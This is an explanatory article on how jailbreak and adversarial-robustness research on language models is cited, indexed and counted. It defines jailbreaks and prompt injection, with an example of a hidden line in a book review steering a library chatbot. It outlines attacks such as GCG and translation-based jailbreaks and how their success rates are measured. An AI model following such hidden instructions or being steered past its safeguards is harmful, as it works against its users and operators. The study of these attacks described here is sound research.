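# Citation patterns in research on jailbreaks and adversarial robustness of language models

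## Background: attack and defense papers, and what a citation records

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Developers train these models further to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output this training should prevent. Adversarial robustness is the broader ability of a system to work correctly on inputs designed to make it fail, and researchers studied it in spam filters and image classifiers long before they studied it in chatbots. Since 2023, researchers have written thousands of papers on attacking language models and defending them. The citations among these papers are the most convenient record of which results later researchers took up, but they are easy to misread because authors cite for many reasons, which a citation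 count doesn't record.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial examples

A public library's chatbot might be trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader who gets it to name the murderer by wording a request cleverly has jailbroken it. Another reader might ask the chatbot to summarize book reviews from the web, where one reviewer has hidden a line telling any chatbot to recommend a particular bookshop. If the chatbot recommends the shop, that line is a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material a model reads that the model follows against the wishes of its user or operator.

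An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, if a library used a model to sort books by photographs of their covers, someone could change a few pixels in one photograph and get a thriller shelved with the cookbooks, though no librarian could see the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a more harmful case, in which a vision system mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs.

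A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection mostly in who the attacker is. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker as a malicious user in a jailbreak and as a malicious third party in a prompt injection, where the user is honest. Usage is looser. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and the NIST taxonomy has a category of "direct" prompt injection in which the user is the attacker. A literature search for one term will therefore also return papers about the other.

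### From altered images to chatbots

According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2004 that spammers could get past simple spam filters with adversarial examples. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs, and one of them showed that the neural networks then transforming image recognition were easy to fool. The problem was unusually clearly defined. An attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, and the attack worked if the network gave the wrong label. Even so, defenses kept failing. Researchers would test a defense against fairly weak attacks and publish it, and then a stronger attack would break it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out guidelines for testing defenses properly. It also gave reasons beyond security for studying them, including that robustness measures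 a kind of progress in machine learning that ordinary accuracy does not.

Willison's series *Prompt injection* opens with attacks on GPT-3, a model OpenAI offered to software developers before ChatGPT existed. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, large numbers of people began writing prompts by hand to get chatbots to break their rules, and shared the results online. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues connected this work with research on automated attacks by trying existing attacks on text models against chatbots. The attacks did poorly. In the setting most favorable to the attacker, the better of two methods succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model without safety training, and 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with some safety training. They did not conclude that Vicuna was safe, because brute-force search found working inputs that the attacks had missed. Altered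 images also worked easily against models that accept pictures as well as text, and they conjectured that better text attacks would also work against text-only models.

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced an automated attack known as GCG, and many others followed. Researchers had treated attacking chatbots "as if it were a (vision) adversarial example problem", as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put it in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The analogy held only in part, since skilled people still routinely outdo the automated methods. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that the move to language models made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, while a wrong image label is a plain fact, and attackers'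 text isn't restricted by anything like the limit on pixel changes in image attacks.

### Attack, defense and benchmark papers

An attack paper mainly contributes a way to make a model fail. It typically describes a method and reports how often it works on several models, alongside the figures for earlier attacks. A defense paper offers a way to prevent such failures. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common at security conferences), Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) sort defenses by whether they aim to detect an attack or prevent it from working. A good defense paper also has to show that the model remains useful, because refusing every request would also stop attacks.

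Benchmark papers supply a shared test for measuring attacks and defenses. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) collected known attacks from papers, practitioners and community submissions, and they state that they invented none. They tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, giving each the same requests with and without the attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them, and the researchers use the difference of 7.57 percentage points to measure how much the attacks weakened the models.

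The categories overlap. The GCG paper is an attack paper, but Zou, Wang and colleagues also released AdvBench with it, a set of harmful requests that others have since used as a benchmark. Some citations to the paper therefore refer to the dataset rather than the attack.

### How papers measure success

Nearly all of these papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack is judged to have worked:

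ASR = requests with a successful attack ÷ all requests tested

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Suppose a tester tries an attack on the library's chatbot, asking for the endings of 20 novels. The judge is a rule that marks a reply as a success unless it contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Twelve replies contain no such phrase, so the ASR is 12/20, or 60%. A librarian reads those twelve and finds that five of them name the wrong murderer or only discuss the plot. With the librarian as judge, the same 20 replies give an ASR of 7/20, or 35%.

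In published work the gap can be far wider. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three models and scored the same 50 requests in several ways. One attack, which relies on translation into less common languages, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when scored by a refusal-phrase rule, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. They read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The rule counted these as successes because it found no refusal in them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that such false positives directly inflate the measured ASR. Early work mostly used phrase rules. According to Rando and colleagues, language models have largely replaced them as judges, but these also fall short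 of human judgment and can themselves be attacked.

The number of tries matters as well. Many papers count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

and Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt reaches about 60% after 90 attempts without having become any better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw the general conclusion. An ASR is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and two of them bear comparison only if both estimate the same thing and both do it accurately. A table that sets a new attack's ASR beside figures copied from older papers will often fail that test.

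Researchers can test a defense with a fixed list of old attacks (a static test) or with attacks designed against that particular defense (an adaptive evaluation). If the library's developers blocked every message containing the word "murderer", the filter would get a perfect score against a list of old prompts that all used the word, but a tester who knew about the filter could quickly get past it by avoiding the word. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses adaptively, broke all of them fully or substantially, and regard anything less than adaptive evaluation as unconvincing. NIST similarly advises people who propose a defense to try to break it themselves. This takes time, and a defense paper's headline figure may depend heavily on how hard its authors tried.

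### From preprint to venue

A paper in this field usually appears first as a preprint on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators screen submissions without reviewing them in depth. Around the same time, the authors submit it for publication, usually to a conference and less often to a journal. Several reviewers, normally anonymous, read and score the paper, the authors reply, and senior reviewers accept or reject it. After a rejection, the authors revise the paper and try the next conference, sometimes more than once. An accepted paper is published in the conference's proceedings. Many conferences also host workshops, where review is lighter.

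Papers on jailbreaks appear at the large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), the language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and the newer COLM) and the main security conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS). COLM is devoted to language models and falls between machine learning and language processing. Reviewers' expectations differ across the three groups. Security reviewers, for example, tend to want a precise statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

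Publication can be slow compared with the pace of the research. Rando and colleagues posted their argument in February 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2026, so for more than a year anyone citing it had to cite the preprint. Some papers gain most of their influence as preprints. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) cites the GCG paper, by then two and a half years old, as an arXiv entry, although it gives a conference for nearly every related work nearby in the reference list.

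Preprints also make it harder to tell which version of a paper an author has cited. Nguyen and colleagues list the PAIR attack as 2023, while *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, lists it as 2025, because the first follows the preprint and the second follows the venue version. A preprint's text can also change after someone cites it. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), now covers work through 2026, so early citations refer to a version with rather different contents.

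### Why authors cite

Authors in this field cite a paper mainly to use its method or data, compare their own results against it, dispute it, or mention it as background. These four categories are a simplification. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citing, suggests five functions: background, methodological, comparison, negational (disputing) and perfunctory, where the citation adds little to the citing paper. The review also found that nearly every study had made up its own categories, which makes their results hard to compare. Background and perfunctory citations are hard to tell apart from the outside, and "mention" can cover both.

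A single citation can stand for several uses of a paper. Nguyen and colleagues cite Zou, Wang and colleagues in their opening sentence for the general point that jailbreaks expose weaknesses in safeguards. They also take their 50 test requests from that paper's AdvBench dataset, include its GCG attack among the eight they compare, and adapt its scoring criterion for their refusal-phrase rule. Their results then show how badly such a rule can mislead. A citation index records all of this as one link, which adds one to the cited paper's count.

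A bare mention also adds one to a work's citation count. The related-work paragraph on jailbreaking in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* names eight works, from early research on adversarial images to recent benchmarks, most of them in half a sentence each. It explicitly connects only one of them, an attack that uses very long inputs, to the paper's own design, since the detectors were built to withstand it. Paragraphs like this are normal and help readers see how a paper relates to earlier work, but they are poor evidence that anyone built on the works they name.

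Critical citations also add to a paper's citation count. Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples of faulty comparison from what they call "well-cited published jailbreaking studies", and their criticism slightly raised those studies' counts. A defense that other researchers repeatedly break may accumulate many citations.

A raw citation count therefore cannot separate papers that built on a work from papers that only mentioned it. Suppose two attack papers have 200 citations each. For the first, 120 of the citing papers ran the attack, while for the second only five did and the rest named it in an introduction. Finding this difference requires reading the citing papers or having a program classify the sentences around each citation, which can introduce errors. A citation's location is a partial clue, since a citation in a methods section is more likely to indicate use than one in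 an opening paragraph.

Citation counts can also miss real use. Hong and colleagues merged prompts from 14 sources into one large dataset, and a researcher who downloads it may well cite only the merged version and not the people who first collected the prompts. Citations also lead to more citations to some degree. Peng and colleagues chose the studies for their review partly by "citation impact", so a paper with many citations was more likely to be included, and more authors would then come across it.

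None of this is specific to AI. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020), which examines the question in mathematics, observes that institutions widely use citation counts to judge research, although many citation researchers do not believe the counts necessarily measure value or impact. The problem is probably worse in jailbreak research, because a new attack paper needs earlier attacks to outperform and a defense paper needs attacks to withstand. Researchers will therefore keep citing a method that became a standard baseline early on, whether or not anyone still thinks it is the best test available.

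## Citation indexes and how a set of papers is assembled

A paper's citation count depends on which citation index (a database of papers and the citations between them) it comes from. Anyone studying jailbreak research through citations has to choose an index and decide which papers count as jailbreak research. A poor choice of papers can distort the results as much as a poor choice of index.

### How the indexes find papers and references

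Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science are subscription products that index journals and conference series chosen by editors or outside experts. Google Scholar instead crawls the web for documents that look scholarly, including copies on authors' own pages, and extracts their references automatically. This gives it very wide coverage. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) mentions two earlier comparisons in which Google Scholar found more citations than any rival. But Google Scholar offers no bulk download, which makes it awkward to use for a study of thousands of papers.

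OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are open indexes, so anyone can download their data. Semantic Scholar comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and gathers papers from publishers and archives such as arXiv. OpenAlex began in 2022 as a replacement for Microsoft's discontinued index. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, its sources include PubMed, arXiv, thousands of university repositories, and Crossref and DataCite, two agencies that register DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers and other documents).

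OpenAlex's *Citations* explains how a reference becomes a citation. The software takes a paper's reference list from Crossref or a similar source, and it can also extract references from the PDF if the paper is free to read. It then searches OpenAlex's existing records for each cited work, using the DOI if there is one and otherwise details such as the title, which is less reliable. A match adds one to the cited work's count. If there is no match, OpenAlex drops the reference. Scopus and Web of Science keep references to works they don't hold. Culbert and colleagues consider the lack of these in OpenAlex a real limitation, because researchers can't rerun the matching with a better method.

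Van Eck and Waltman point out in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints* that arXiv registers its DOIs at DataCite. An index that relied on Crossref alone would therefore miss most preprints on jailbreaks. Several smaller preprint servers use Crossref but supply no reference lists, so the citations in their papers are easy to miss.

*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that OpenAlex more often lacks references for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for both institutional prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references listed. Citation counts from OpenAlex will therefore tend to reflect what authors at well-known institutions cite.

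### Preprints and their published versions

A jailbreak paper that appears on arXiv and later at a conference can have two records, each with its own citation count. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar try to group the versions under one entry. Scopus and Web of Science mainly index published papers, although Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, sells a separate index of preprints. A citation to the arXiv version may not count toward the published paper's total in Scopus or Web of Science, so that total can miss a sizeable part of the paper's impact.

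OpenAlex is also supposed to merge versions. OpenAlex's *Locations* describes a preprint, an accepted manuscript and a journal article as three "locations" of one work, which the software matches by DOI, arXiv number, PubMed number, or title and author. OpenAlex's *Repositories* describes a common failure in which a repository creates its own DOI for a paper without also recording the publisher's DOI, and the copy becomes a separate work. This can happen to jailbreak papers because arXiv now gives every preprint a DOI and many machine-learning conference papers have no DOI of their own. Matching then depends largely on the title, which authors often change between versions.

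Citation indexes can contain large errors. In *Older works referencing newer works*, a post on an online forum for OpenAlex users, Srivatsa (2025) asked why a paper from 2020 seemed to cite one from 2025. The cited paper was "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 conference paper that introduced the type of neural network behind modern language models. Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University replied that OpenAlex had apparently given it the wrong year and a DOI from an unreliable preprint server. OpenAlex showed fewer than 7,000 citations to the paper, while Google Scholar, which had grouped about 70 versions of it, showed more than 200,000.

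Matching can also add citations that nobody made. The forum discussion *Publications with many more citations in OpenAlex than in other databases* includes an Indonesian article from 2024 with over 2,700 citations in OpenAlex and none in Crossref. Most of the papers listed as citing it were older than the article. Duplicate records have a similar but smaller effect. One article discussed in another thread, *Help*, has 38 references in its PDF and 43 in OpenAlex, partly because some of the works it cites have two records each.

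Errors of this size are easy to find in a famous paper's citation count. It would be much harder to notice that a defense paper with 60 citations should have 90, and a study of a few thousand papers could contain many such cases. One quick check, which Schubert suggested, is to look for papers with many citations from work published before them.

### How much of the literature each index covers

Culbert and colleagues made the largest comparison of OpenAlex with the subscription indexes, using data from 2023. They counted linked references, which are references that lead to another record in the same database. Across each full database, OpenAlex averaged 7.6 linked references per record, against 16.9 in Web of Science and 18.7 in Scopus. But OpenAlex had more than three times as many records as either, and many of the extra ones had short reference lists. Among the 16.8 million records from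 2015 to 2022 that all three databases shared, OpenAlex averaged 34.9 linked references, and Web of Science and Scopus 33.4 each. When the researchers counted only references to work from 1996 onward, Scopus averaged 33.4, OpenAlex 31.8 and Web of Science 31.2.

This is good evidence that OpenAlex is about as complete as its paid rivals for mainstream journal articles, but weaker evidence that it is for jailbreak research. Culbert and colleagues matched records by DOI, so they left out records without one, including 21.7 million in OpenAlex from those years. They compared only papers that were also in both Scopus and Web of Science, which rules out work that exists only as a preprint. They counted references without checking whether each one pointed to the right paper.

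Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex have similar coverage of references. Haupka (2025), in *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, compared them using about 37.5 million journal articles from 2015 to 2023. OpenAlex had 25.5 linked references per article and Semantic Scholar 23.3, though the Semantic Scholar data were six months older. Semantic Scholar had more references for about 9 million of the articles, so using both would recover citations that either one misses. Haupka also found articles whose references appeared on Semantic Scholar's website but not in the data it supplies to programs, and others whose publishers had withheld the references. The comparison again excluded conference papers.

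Open indexes also change quickly. In November 2025 OpenAlex replaced its entire system with a rewrite named Walden, which added 190 million works according to Priem (2025), *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the data before and after the change for publications from 2018 to 2024. Records whose main source was a repository rose by 540%, while those whose main source was a conference fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. Many of the conference papers are presumably still there under another label, but a search limited to conferences would make the field appear to have shrunk. Most of the new works sit in a separate layer that ordinary searches skip. The default view has over 320 million works and the full one over 510 million, according to OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus*. The same query can therefore return very different totals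 depending on the date and settings.

### Missing arXiv papers in OpenAlex

Three weeks after the rewrite, Miura (2025) reported on the OpenAlex forum that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing from the index. The figure was 37% for quantitative biology and 74% for astrophysics, while most other preprint servers were missing less than 2% of their papers. The missing arXiv papers were mostly from 2007 to 2021. Miura suspected that this was because arXiv began assigning DOIs only around 2022.

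It is unclear whether OpenAlex has since closed the gap. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) matched 97.4% of 2.6 million arXiv preprints to OpenAlex records. Only 68,065 preprints across all fields were unmatched, far fewer than the earlier figure would imply for computer science alone. But the paper dates its OpenAlex data to "1. May" without giving a year, and its preprints run only to 2024, so the data may well be from May 2025, before the forum post. In that case, the rewrite could have caused the gap, or the two counts could have used different methods. Some of the missing papers might also be in the layer that searches skip by default, which Miura's post doesn't mention.

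OpenAlex had not announced a fix for missing arXiv papers by the spring of 2026. Its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) still listed "arXiv bugs" as work to do, but the examples were language detection, repository locations and missing PDFs, not missing papers. Readers can check whether OpenAlex includes particular papers by looking up their arXiv numbers.

The gap matters less for papers on jailbreaks than the 24% suggests, since nearly all of them came out after 2021. It matters more for the older research on adversarial examples, much of which appeared on arXiv between 2013 and 2021. If a 2018 paper is missing, so are its citation count and its citations of other papers. A study tracing jailbreak research back to work on altered images could then find weaker links than exist.

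### Ways to assemble a corpus

A study's corpus is the set of papers it analyzes. A good corpus includes few irrelevant papers (high precision) and omits few relevant ones (high recall). People who build one usually start with a keyword search, a hand-curated list, a trained classifier or the reference lists of surveys.

Keyword search is the easiest method to repeat, but often the least accurate. "Jailbreak" meant removing Apple's restrictions on iPhone software long before chatbots existed, so the search also returns papers on "iOS jailbreak" detection in banking apps. "Adversarial" also matches papers on generative adversarial networks, a way of producing images that has little to do with security. Adding "language model" to the query removes most of these false hits but also excludes relevant papers. The title *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* contains neither "jailbreak"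 nor "language model", and the title of the GCG paper doesn't contain "jailbreak" either.

Searching abstracts as well as titles helps when the index includes abstracts. OpenAlex's *Attributes* puts the share of works from 2022 with an abstract at just over 60%. A search of Scopus and Web of Science, the two indexes Singh and Gupta used in their study of the field, will miss most work that exists only as a preprint. A search for "jailbreak" will make the subject seem to begin around 2023, partly because earlier researchers described similar attacks in other words. OpenAlex now offers a search by meaning, which should help with synonyms but makes it harder to explain exactly why the search included a given paper.

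Hand-curated lists, many of them on the code-sharing site GitHub, have fewer false hits because somebody has looked at each paper, but their gaps are harder to see. Maintainers add papers they come across, and authors can often propose their own, which favors people who promote their work. Many lists also stop growing when the maintainer loses interest, and someone using such a list to study the field might mistake that for a decline in research.

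A classifier is a program trained on labeled examples to identify relevant papers. It can go through far more papers than a person can, and at least one public list of papers in this area was made with one. But because relevant papers are rare, even an accurate classifier can accept more irrelevant papers than relevant ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 computer science papers concern attacks on language models, and that a classifier accepts 90% of them and 1% of the others. Its list will contain 900 relevant papers and 990 irrelevant ones. The classifier will also tend to miss papers unlike its training examples, such as those on an unusual type of attack.

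Survey reference lists are probably the worst starting point for a study of citations, although they are convenient because experts have already chosen and sorted the papers. Every paper on such a list has at least one citation by definition, and some surveys, including the one by Peng and colleagues, use citation impact as a criterion for inclusion. A corpus built this way can't show how much of the literature later researchers ignored, because it leaves out the ignored papers. The same objection applies to collecting every paper that cites a famous attack.

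The results of statistical studies of citations, such as the one by Chu and colleagues, depend on how the set of papers was assembled as much as on the statistics. A careful researcher would combine several methods of finding papers, remove duplicates, and read a random sample to estimate how many papers don't belong. Comparing the set with an independent list gives a rough idea of how many relevant papers are missing.

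### Citation density and normalized counts

An older paper has had more time to collect citations. The simplest correction is citation density:

citation density = citations received ÷ days since public release

A paper with 150 citations after 300 days has a density of 0.5 citations per day. This is an average, and citations don't arrive at a steady rate. A new paper usually gets few at first, because other researchers need time to read it and finish their own papers, and an old one may get fewer as people move on. Density is also erratic for very recent papers. A paper with three citations in its first ten days has a density of 0.3 per day, and one more citation would raise that by a third.

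The release date should be the day the first version became public, which in this field is normally the arXiv date. In OpenAlex, the publication date on a merged record is that of the main version, usually the published one, and other versions may be earlier, according to the Attributes page. Dividing citations by the days since the conference therefore overstates the citation density of every paper that spent a year as a preprint.

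The other common correction compares a paper with its peers:

normalized citations = citations received ÷ average citations of papers of the same field, year and type

A score of 1 is average, and a paper with 60 citations in a group that averages 12 scores 5. OpenAlex's version, the field-weighted citation impact, counts citations from the year of publication and the three years after it, for both the paper and the group. OpenAlex includes many uncited works, and it acknowledges that they lower the average and so raise the scores of cited papers.

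Normalizing citation counts by field and year works better for comparing distant subjects, such as chemistry and history, than for comparing papers within a young one. A paper from January 2024 is measured against the same average as one from December 2024, although it has had eleven more months to be cited. The "field" is also a broad subfield, so if papers on language models receive more citations than the rest of computer science, an ordinary jailbreak paper can score highly simply because it is about language models. OpenAlex gives each work a single subfield based on its text, so two similar papers could also be measured against different averages.

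### Skewed distributions and self-citations

Citation counts are highly skewed, with a few papers receiving a large share of all citations and many receiving almost none. For example, nine hypothetical papers might have 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 18 and 1,400 citations. Their mean is 160, although eight of them have 18 or fewer. The median, the middle value when the papers are ordered by citation count, is 4. If the most-cited paper had 14,000 citations instead, the mean would rise to 1,560 and the median would still be 4.

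A comparison of attack papers with defense papers should report medians or percentiles, since one very famous attack could decide a comparison of means. If more than half of the papers in a set have no citations, however, the median is zero regardless of the rest, and a measure such as the share of papers with at least ten citations is more informative. Normalized counts don't solve the problem of skew, because they divide by a mean, and most papers in a skewed field will score below 1.

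Researchers often also remove self-citations, usually defined as citations in which the two papers share at least one author. Self-citations can be legitimate, since a team that improves its own attack has to cite the original, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone else took up the work. The shared-author rule is stricter for papers with many authors, because a paper with 30 authors loses citations from later work by any of the 30.

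Removing self-citations also requires knowing which papers each person wrote. In their 2023 data, Culbert and colleagues saw OpenAlex link some authors with Chinese names to more than 10,000 publications each, evidently because it had combined several people. Such errors make independent citations look like self-citations, while splitting one person into two hides real self-citations. OpenAlex separated about 3.2 million wrongly combined author profiles in early 2026 and planned to work next on profiles it had wrongly split.

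### A worked example

The two papers in this example are invented. Paper A describes an attack, has been public for 1,000 days, and has 500 citations. Paper B describes a defense. It appeared on arXiv 400 days ago and at a conference 150 days ago. It has 320 citations, 180 to the preprint and 140 to the conference version, and no paper cites both versions.

| Record | Citations | Days since release | Citations per day |
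|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Paper B, versions merged | 320 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Paper B, preprint record only | 180 | 400 | 0.45 |
| Paper B, conference record only | 140 | 150 | 0.93 |

Paper A has more citations than Paper B (500 to 320), but Paper B has a higher density (0.80 citations per day to 0.50). If the index has failed to merge the two versions of Paper B and a researcher looks up only the arXiv record, Paper B's measured density drops to 0.45, below Paper A's, even though the citations themselves haven't changed.

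A researcher who found the conference record instead would overestimate the citation density. That record has fewer citations than the preprint record, but dividing them by only 150 days gives 0.93 per day. The largest error comes from merging the citations correctly but counting days from the conference date. This gives 320 ÷ 150, or about 2.1 citations per day, which is more than two and a half times the true figure.

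## Counts and maps of the literature

Estimates of the size of this literature range from 179 jailbreak attacks and defenses to nearly 50,000 papers on language-model safety in Semantic Scholar. These estimates are based on different databases and different definitions of the subject. Each paper also counts equally, so a defense that Nasr and colleagues broke adds as much to a total as one that held up.

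### Carlini's list and its continuation

Nicholas Carlini kept a well-known list of papers on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university now continues the list with a program that collects new papers from arXiv every week. By September 1, 2026, the program had added 2,806 papers submitted since September 15, 2025.

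The program chooses papers by their words. It gives each word in a text a weight, known as TF-IDF:

weight = how often the word appears in the text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

A word such as "the" gets a weight near zero because almost every text contains it, while "perturbation" gets a high one. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, multiplies each weight by a number learned from Carlini's entries, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0% and 100%. The public list shows every paper that scores at least 40%.

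In a test on papers that the group had kept out of the training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, which means that a randomly chosen relevant paper would score higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8% of the time. The AUC measures how well the classifier ranks papers, not how many irrelevant papers score above the 40% cutoff. That cutoff is fairly generous, because if the scores work as probabilities, a paper at 40% is more likely than not to be irrelevant. About a quarter of the 226 papers that Waseda University lists for August 2026 score below 50%. They include a game-theory paper on allocating defensive resources and a study of Spectre, a flaw in computer processors, neither of which looks like a paper on adversarial examples.

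However, some papers near the 40% cutoff are clearly relevant to jailbreaks. A benchmark for prompt injection scores 41%, and a paper on whether a model's internal signals reveal successful jailbreaks scores 43%. The top papers in the August list are mostly about image recognition, network intrusion and malware. Only about a dozen of the 226 titles contain the word "jailbreak", and none of those scores above 89%. The classifier learned its vocabulary from Carlini's list, which goes back well before ChatGPT, so it is probably worse at recognizing papers on language models and misses some that score just below the cutoff.

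The combined total of about 16,500 papers is therefore a reasonable estimate for adversarial machine learning as a whole, including attacks on images, audio and robots, but a poor one for jailbreaks. The continuation also shows little recent growth, averaging about 244 papers a month over its first year, with 220 in July 2026 and 226 in August. Research on adversarial examples in the older sense may have leveled off, or the classifier may be missing newer papers because its vocabulary is out of date.

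A similar list by Lorenz, *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)*, includes papers that focus mainly on adversarial examples or use them extensively. Lorenz can't guarantee that it is complete, because so many papers now appear each year.

### Safety papers at the large conferences

Conferences publish the number of papers they accept, so a count of their papers can give a share as well as a total. One count used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper was placed in one of four classes: AI safety; reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. AI safety accounted for 2,328 papers (4.2%).

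| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the conferences grew about 4.4-fold and the share of safety papers grew about 25-fold. The largest jump in share came between 2023 and 2024, about when papers begun after ChatGPT's release would have started to pass review.

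The model also gave each safety paper a main topic. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had the most papers (657), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286) and safeguards (199). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. There is no separate figure for jailbreak papers, which are presumably divided among the last three topics.

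Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. They used 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the main language-processing ones and three on ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. These shares are close to those in the table, but the two counts aren't independent, because both relied on DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes.

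The two counts give nearly the same share of safety research on attacks and robustness. Silva and Oduro's models classified 422 papers as red-teaming and 127 as adversarial robustness, together 25.2% of their safety papers, compared with 25.1% in the count of three conferences. But Silva and Oduro's count has more than three times as many papers on red-teaming as on robustness, while the conference count has slightly more on robustness. Part of the reason may be that Silva and Oduro included language-processing conferences. A quarter seems a fair estimate for the two topics together, but it would be unwise to rely on the separate figures for each.

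The counts also disagree about the early years. In the count of three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but according to Silva and Oduro, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models. This may be because they classed robustness papers as safety when they concerned language models or agents, but as reliability when they concerned a narrow image model, which excluded most of the older work on altered images from their safety count. There were only a few dozen safety papers in 2020, so a handful of such decisions could change the ranking of topics.

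To check their labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Gemma 4, repeat the classification on samples. The two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether a paper belonged in the study, and in 85% on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to count. For the second question, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Most papers passed that test, so the models would often have agreed by chance.

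Silva and Oduro also recorded the safety papers' methods. About 21% of the papers designed attacks, and 1.1% included a study of people. Nearly all the papers (94%) relied on automated metrics, which can be badly wrong about jailbreaks.

Broader definitions of safety research produce larger shares and slower growth. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences for keywords on subjects including hate speech, misinformation and factual accuracy. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of the total) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12%). The share grew by about a third on their definition, compared with sixfold in the table above. Both figures could be right, because work on bias and factual errors was already common in 2022, while newer topics, including jailbreaks, started from almost nothing.

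### Counts limited to language models

Two smaller collections leave out images. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) analyzes 932 arXiv papers on attacks and safety in language models, dating from early 2023 to the first half of 2026. The papers come from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models. Promptfoo doesn't publish formal criteria for including a paper, so 932 is a minimum, and the true number of papers on the subject could be much higher.

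*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) is a survey that covers only jailbreaks. It draws on searches of six databases and several conferences for work from 2022 to August 2026, and on citations followed from influential papers. This produced 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defenses. Removing duplicates and irrelevant work left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defenses. The screening reduced the ratio of attacks to defenses from about three to one to less than two to one, so the balance between them depends on which papers are counted.

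### Singh and Gupta's study of published papers

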